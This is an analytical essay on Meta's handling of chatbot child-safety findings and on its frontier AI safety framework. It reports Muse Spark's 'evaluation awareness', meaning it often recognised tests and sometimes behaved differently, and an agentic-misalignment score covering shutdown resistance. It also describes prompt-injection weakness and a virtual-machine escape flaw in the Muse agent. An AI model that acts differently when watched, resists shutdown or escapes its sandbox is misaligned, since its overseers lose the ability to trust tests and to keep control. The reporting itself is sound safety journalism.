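| Calling a child's body "a work of art" | Acceptable |
| Describing sexual actions to a child during role-play | Unacceptable |
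| Helping a user argue that Black people are "dumber than white people" | Acceptable |
| Giving false medical information | Acceptable |

*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the ban on describing sexual actions. The ban makes the rule on children look more deliberate, because whoever wrote it had thought about what to allow and what to prohibit.

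The document said that "acceptable" replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it didn't tell anyone to make chatbots flirt with children. But reviewers use rules like these to decide what counts as a mistake. If a chatbot had flirted with a user who said she was 13, a reviewer following the standards would have passed the reply, and the people training the chatbot would have had no reason to correct it.

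Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions that month. According to PC Gamer, a company representative called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualizes children. Meta did not comment on the rule that allowed chatbots to demean people for characteristics such as race.

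The rule is harder to dismiss as an oversight than a single bad example would be, even in a document of that length, because it was in a section about children that three departments had approved, and staff had discussed romance chatbots for under-18s the year before. In a letter published by his office, Senator Edward Markey called the inclusion "inexplicable" even if it was an error, and noted that Meta says it prohibits children from using its platforms.

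Meta may well have had a stricter policy elsewhere that the standards contradicted. If so, the approvers either missed the contradiction or didn't think it mattered. The reporting doesn't show that Zuckerberg read the passage, so the passage is better evidence of a failed review than of a decision by him. Similar departments had blocked safety changes to Facebook's feed ranking, but in this case the approvers accepted a rule that Meta disowned as soon as a reporter asked about it.

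Meta had also received public warnings. Common Dreams reported that the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action had issued an advisory about Meta's chatbot and children four months earlier, at about the time of The Wall Street Journal's investigation. Markey's letter urged Meta "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots. Deleting a few passages is easy, so technical difficulty can't explain why Meta kept them until August.

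### The failed test of June 2025

At the New Mexico trial in February 2026, Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for the state, told the jury about an internal test of a Meta chatbot. He cited a report dated 6 June 2025 on the results of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke replies that the rules forbid.

| Category | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
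| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy testified that Meta's chatbots broke the company's own content policies almost two-thirds of the time. Meta answered that it had not launched the product, because the tests had revealed these failures.

If Meta is right, the figures describe a chatbot that no child could have used, and the title of NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, which the Axios story shares, gives the wrong impression. Meta's staff tested the chatbot before release and found that it usually failed in the most serious category, so the company held it back. Meta deserves credit for that decision, but also criticism for refusing parental controls.

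The results were bad enough to justify stopping the launch, though they don't mean that two-thirds of ordinary conversations would have gone wrong. Suppose users had a million conversations with the chatbot, and one in every 1,000 included an attempt like those in the child-exploitation tests. About 668 of the 1,000 attempts would succeed, which is less than 0.07% of all conversations. A company could make that sound reassuring, much as it could with a low prevalence figure. But for a user who kept trying, the chance of at least one forbidden reply in three attempts would be

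1 − (1 − 0.668)³ ≈ 96%

This assumes that the attempts are independent. A chatbot that refuses once may be more likely to refuse a similar request, which would lower the figure, but a determined user would probably still have succeeded quickly.

Meta gave its account of why the launch stopped in response to damaging testimony. The account is fairly credible, because anyone who had used the product could contradict it. It is harder to judge Meta's general attitude to safety from the decision. Meta had no existing engagement to lose by holding back an unreleased product, but it could lose engagement by restricting companions that teenagers already talk to. The test also came two months after The Wall Street Journal's article, when managers had good reason to fear another story about sexual chatbots.

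The failure rates also depend on which rules the testers applied. In June 2025, the content risk standards still allowed romantic conversations with children. If the testers used those standards, a romantic reply to a child would have counted as a pass, and the results would understate how often the chatbot said things most parents would object to.

By then, AI Studio had been open to the public for 11 months. The report tested an unreleased product, so it can't show whether the chatbots already in use were safer. The same test on those chatbots would have been far more useful to a jury deciding what Meta had told young people about the risks of its platforms.

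Meta had asked the court to exclude any mention of its AI chatbots from the trial, and two legal experts told Wired that its requests to exclude evidence were unusually broad, according to *Meta seeks to limit evidence in child safety case*. The state complained that Meta had not fully handed over its internal chatbot records. Meta replied that the records were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. The relevance argument had some basis, because the state had sued before the companions came out. But if Meta had succeeded, the public might never have learned that it had stopped a dangerous product, since this evidence in Meta's favour came out only because the state wanted to use the test results against it.

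### Restrictions on teenagers' access

Since August 2025 Meta has added a series of restrictions, each of which followed pressure from outside the company.

| Date | Change | Pressure beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Removed the passages allowing romantic role-play with children | Questions from Reuters |
| Soon afterwards | Began training chatbots to avoid self-harm and inappropriate romantic talk with teenagers, and limited which characters minors could use | The Reuters report and inquiries by a senator and 44 state attorneys general |
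| October 2025 | Announced that parents would be able to block some or all AI characters | Lawsuits and continuing criticism |
| January 2026 | Announced the suspension of teenagers' access to all AI characters | Federal and Texas investigations, and two trials about to begin |
| July 2026 | Announced alerts to parents when a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide | Verdicts against Meta in March |
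| October 2026 | Let parents see the topics of their children's chats in the Meta AI app | The New Mexico order and the national settlement in August |

Meta may have started work on some of these features before the criticism, so the order of events doesn't prove that pressure caused every change. The evidence for pressure is strongest for the deleted passages, because Meta said it removed them after receiving Reuters' questions. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* describes the training changes that followed as interim measures.

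Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, about 19 months after employees discussed the refusal of a similar proposal. Parents would be able to block characters and get "insights" into what their children discussed, but would not be able to read full chats. By then the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

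Meta had still not released the parental controls when it announced on 23 January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters, as Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) noted. The announcement came three days before the staff's messages became public. The suspension was much stronger than the controls staff had wanted in 2024, because it did not depend on parents to act.

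Meta's suspension of teen access to AI characters applied worldwide, on all of its apps. It covered users whose stated birthday made them minors, and users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software judged to be teenagers, according to WTOP's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. Teenagers who lied about their age and were not detected by the software could still use the characters. Meta said the suspension would last until a new version was ready. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reported that the new characters would give age-appropriate replies and keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

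Meta's later measures concerned the Meta AI assistant, which teenagers could still use and which the content risk standards had also covered. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) described the July alerts as part of a set of new safety tools. In October Meta extended its supervision tools to the separate Meta AI app. According to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026), parents around the world could use them to monitor and restrict their teenagers' activity.

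*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can see the topics their children ask Meta AI about but not the conversations. This is a sensible compromise for a teenager who asks about something private, but it gives parents less help in spotting a harmful reply, because the same topic could cover good or dangerous advice.

The strongest outside restriction came from the New Mexico First Judicial District Court in August 2026. In his judgment, Judge Biedscheid noted that Meta had presented evidence at trial that teenagers often get around its age checks and other safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He found that misuse by teenagers and other users was foreseeable. The messages from January 2024 support that finding, since Meta's own safety staff had foreseen part of the problem.

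In 2026, Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualized conversations between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexual or romantic encounter with a minor. Sinha and Davis had objected to something very similar more than two and a half years earlier, and Zuckerberg had reportedly agreed with them.

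The order runs for five years and excludes WhatsApp, although the content risk standards had covered chatbots there too. The judge left WhatsApp out because it doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That is a good reason to exempt it from the rules on recommendations, but it has little to do with what a chatbot says in a private conversation. Meta must report on compliance twice a year, with the first report due by 31 December 2026. An appeal could pause the five-year period if Meta posts a bond.

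The national settlement does not give teenagers outside New Mexico the same legal protection. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said he had hoped the settlement would directly ban romantic and sexualized chatbot interactions with minors. He had an obvious interest in showing that his state had won more than the others, but the comparison is fair on chatbots. He was already drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots, and it could apply to companies that had not been defendants in his case.

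## How Meta handles safety findings about its most capable AI models

Since April 2026, the Meta AI assistant has run on Muse Spark, a frontier model, meaning one among the most generally capable of its time. Meta tests such models for dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that are rarer and much larger than a chatbot's flirting. It has also published rules for what it will do if a test reveals such a danger, but it had no comparable public rules for its research on Instagram.

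Meta's rules for its most capable AI models are in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called this version "significantly updated and more rigorous" than the original from February 2025, which it wrote after signing voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety in May 2024.

### What counts as a dangerous finding

The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Loss of control is new in the 2026 version. Meta assesses it by asking whether a model could defeat pre-release tests or later monitoring, rather than by trying to list the disasters that might follow.

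The framework covers only harms that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta leaves harms that "unfold gradually" to its other safety processes. The framework would therefore exclude nearly everything Meta's researchers found about social media, since depression and polarization develop slowly and have many causes. It would also exclude harms from romantic chatbots for teenagers. A good record under the framework would be little evidence of how Meta now treats such findings.

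Meta rates each model as it would be without safeguards.

| Rating | What the model could do | What Meta promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any catastrophic scenario | It may release the model |
| High | Could substantially contribute to one if released | It will release the model only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Could substantially contribute during development, or would uniquely enable a scenario that Meta cannot prevent | It will continue development only if the risk is "within acceptable levels" |

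In the 2025 version, Meta promised to "stop development" of a critical-risk model if it could not reduce the danger. The new version no longer includes those words. Elsewhere it still says Meta will continue only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, which implies a halt in the meantime, but the phrase "acceptable levels" gives Meta's leaders more discretion. Meta also promises to protect a critical-risk model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only as far as is "commercially practicable".

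The cybersecurity rules are the most precise. Testers start with simple hacking exercises and give the model ten attempts at each. If it succeeds on at least 75% of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not release it until harder tests are complete. Allowing ten attempts makes this a sensitive alarm. A model that solves an exercise only 13% of the time will, if the attempts are independent, solve it at least once in ten with a probability of

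1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

The model keeps the high rating if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alert.

Meta's example for biology is looser. On BioTIER, a test with questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon, Meta would accept a model that answers 80% of the questions safely in ordinary use and 40% when someone uses typical tricks to get around the safeguards. A user who knew the tricks could then get unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and as minimums it may raise.

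### Who assesses and who decides

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into well-defended networks. Under the framework, this is what should follow:

1. Testers give the model tools and try to get the most out of it, so that they measure the upper limit of the danger.
2. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a rating.
3. Engineers build safeguards, and testers attack them.
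4. The research or product team reviews the remaining risk, along with people from other departments "as needed".
5. The two officials ask for more tests or safeguards, or approve the release. The Chief AI Officer has to agree to any deployment.
6. Meta publishes a preparedness report with its results and reasons.

Facebook's integrity staff needed approval to change the news feed, and the existing product kept running while they waited. Under the framework, by contrast, the new model needs approval, so doing nothing favours caution.

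However, the people who approve the model also want to release it. Fortune (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang was Chief AI Officer when Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang led that division, and the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's board oversees compliance, but Zuckerberg can replace the board. No step in the decision process requires agreement from anyone outside the company.

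The complaints process has the same weakness. Meta promises employees protection from retaliation and a confidential way to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports ultimately go to an internal governance team and the same two officials, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer approved a model too early would go partly to that officer.

Meta once had a separate team for some of this work. In November 2023, The Information reported that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members into the group building generative AI products. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible development across the company. Specialists on a product team hear about problems earlier and can fix more of them, but they work for managers with launch dates to meet. Similarly, the preparedness, red-teaming and alignment staff who now test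 the Muse models belong to the division that builds them.

Meta also reviews the risks of every new launch, and the framework cites this review as a further check. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues, but the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. A frontier model should count as complex, but a new feature built on an approved model, as the romantic chatbots were, might not.

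### What Meta did with the findings about Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how the company applied these rules. Testers could not rule out that the model without safeguards would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so Meta rated it high-risk. Engineers then added refusals, monitoring and ways to detect persistent misuse. With these safeguards, the model scored 98% on BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower and released the model.

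Meta acted on Muse Spark because its staff could not rule out that the model would help a terrorist, although nobody had shown that it would. With cosmetic-surgery filters, by contrast, Zuckerberg had treated a lack of data as a reason not to act.

The findings on loss of control were less reassuring. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaved well only when it thought it was being tested, the results would be useless. The framework lists nearly the same danger among its loss-of-control scenarios.

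Meta investigated and found evidence that the model's awareness of being tested had changed its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision, and most of them used public materials that the model might have seen in training. On Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never remarked that it was being tested. Meta admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could still make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

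That response was reasonable for Muse Spark, whose limited abilities made such a deception unlikely. The model solved none of the ten scenarios in one realistic hacking benchmark. The response is less reassuring as a precedent, because the argument for it weakens as models become more capable.

Another result deserved more attention than it got. On a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behaviour such as resisting being shut down, Muse Spark scored 47.7, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored zero. Meta called its model's tendencies "within acceptable thresholds". If Muse Spark sometimes behaved better because it noticed the test, 47.7 may be an underestimate. (The rivals' zeros may be too good for the same reason.)

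Still, Meta published all this itself, including comparisons that made its model look worse than its competitors' models. In August 2021, by contrast, it sent senators none of its own studies of teenagers.

Two later models followed the same pattern. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, a version with longer reasoning kept the same risk ratings. In July 2026 Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards posed high risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology, and it again released the model with safeguards. In each case the safeguards Meta chose allowed the launch to proceed, and no published case shows what Meta does when its safeguards are not enough to allow a launch.

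### The launch of the Muse agent

The best evidence about launch pressure comes from Muse, an AI agent that can read a user's email, book travel and make payments. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026. Sheasha (2026) explained its protections the same day in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, so that users could judge how far to trust it.

In April, Meta's testers found that Muse Spark was weak against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 3.0% for the three rival models. Meta presented the figures as a baseline for the future because Muse Spark could not yet act through users' accounts. Five months later, Meta was selling an agent that could. Muse may have been much better protected by then, so the April figures don't measure its safety, but Meta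 had time to prepare for the problem.

A different weakness appeared just before the launch. Each user's agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that should isolate it from everything else. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that engineers found several ways out of it. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases, according to a Meta source and internal documents. The problem reached Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends on it.

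The work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", according to an internal post by three executives, so some of it probably continued after the launch. Koebler's anonymous source, who may have been unusually pessimistic, said Meta wanted the fixes done without delaying Muse and called the results "half-baked protections". The internal post confirms that the work was rushed, which is common before a big launch, but doesn't show how good the fixes were. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe.

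Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed Muse for months (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). If safety was the reason, Meta had already given up valuable time. Koebler's account doesn't contradict this, because a company can accept a long delay early on and still refuse a short one once it has set a release date.

Outside researchers soon found more flaws. The security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already on a Mac could take control of the agent, and Meta fixed the flaw within a day, according to Columbus's *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026). Another researcher found a way into users' virtual machines. Meta at first gave this flaw the third-highest of its five severity ratings and was adding a clearer warning for users, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security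 vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026).

These findings got a much faster response than Béjar's email did, but they were also easier to act on. A security flaw has a definite fix that drives away few users, and the harm in strangers reading a person's email is clear without a survey.

### What the law now requires

In 2021 no American law required Facebook to publish its research on teenagers or report its findings to a regulator. Haugen's legal protection came from securities law. Two newer laws deal with frontier AI directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

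| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing risk | Publish a framework, follow it, and summarise the results when releasing a model | Test models that pose systemic risk and reduce the risk |
| Serious incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
| Employees who report danger | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive |
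| Powers of officials | The attorney general can sue | The Commission can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces the company's most capable models, which were released in October 2026 and trained at a gigawatt-scale data centre. Their training very probably exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold.

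SB 53 makes some of Meta's promises legally binding, because it requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whereas the states that sued over Instagram had to rely on general consumer-protection law for a similar claim. Meta must also regularly send California a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, which outsiders would otherwise never see.

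But Meta writes the framework and can rewrite it as long as it publishes the change and explains why. The fine is also tiny for Meta. $1 million is less than three minutes of its 2025 revenue, while 3% of that revenue would be about $6 billion. Bad publicity and a lawsuit by the attorney general may worry the company more than a $1 million fine.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who found that a model could help make a weapon would be well protected, but a researcher who found that it made lonely teenagers more lonely would need protection from another source.

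In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how a company can comply with the AI Act. Kaplan, by then chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe. Some large European companies had similar worries about the AI rules. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, which makes it hard to argue that a frontier company could not operate under the code.

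The Act still applies to Meta despite its refusal, so Meta has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Meta wants to hide findings, though it shows that Meta prefers to set its own terms for disclosing them.

### Will Meta treat AI findings as it treated social media findings?

Zvika Krieger led Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, the year the company disbanded it. He told NPR, for its report on automated reviews, that most product managers and engineers were not experts in the risks under review and that Meta did not evaluate them mainly on avoiding those risks. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation. She thought a company that wanted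 both speed and quality would have to use more AI in its reviews, but that people needed to check the results.

Krieger's point about incentives applies to any division that has to release products. It applies less to the testing of frontier models than to the many smaller features built on them, because Meta releases only a few frontier models a year and has specialists to examine them.

Zuckerberg set out Meta's position in September 2026, when he rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown in AI development. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports his view that each company should make sure its own technology is safe. He said that a company could pause development over safety concerns, according to *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (Reuters, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*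 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that he expected much of the pressure for safety to come from market forces. He argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so "labs have a strong natural incentive" to prevent this. He also counted on legal liability, according to *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026).

The argument works well for an agent that loses its owner's money, and it explains why Meta fixed Wardle's flaw in a day. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon and gets it has no reason to leave, and the victims, who may never have used the product, can't punish Meta by leaving. Zuckerberg had relied on a similar incentive in 2021, when he cited advertisers' dislike of angry content, but that dislike had not stopped the news feed from spreading such content.

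Liability has a mixed record too. The threat of lawsuits does eventually work, since the 2026 settlement forced Meta to adopt several changes that its staff had proposed years before. But a delay that long would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Liability can also discourage a company from learning about a danger, as when lawyers removed figures on harmful content from a presentation for Instagram's leaders. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring the company to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary.

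Whether Meta acts on a safety finding probably depends more on how much acting would hurt its business than on the type of technology. Meta lost almost no ordinary users by training Muse Spark to refuse questions about nerve agents, whereas its growth team had expected Instagram to lose some teenage users if accounts were made private. Meta's good conduct over Muse Spark is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the only adequate safeguard were to abandon a model after spending billions of dollars on it.

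Such a decision would be harder in one respect than those about Instagram. Meta could have tested private accounts on a random group of teenagers and counted the unwanted messages, but nobody can run that kind of experiment on a catastrophe. The Chief AI Officer would have to rely on expert judgement and on test scores from a model that may detect when it is being tested. An executive who wanted proof of harm before acting, as Zuckerberg did over the filters, would never get it in time. The most valuable part of the framework is Meta's promise to treat an unresolved danger as a real one, which Meta has so far kept in cases where doing so required little sacrifice.
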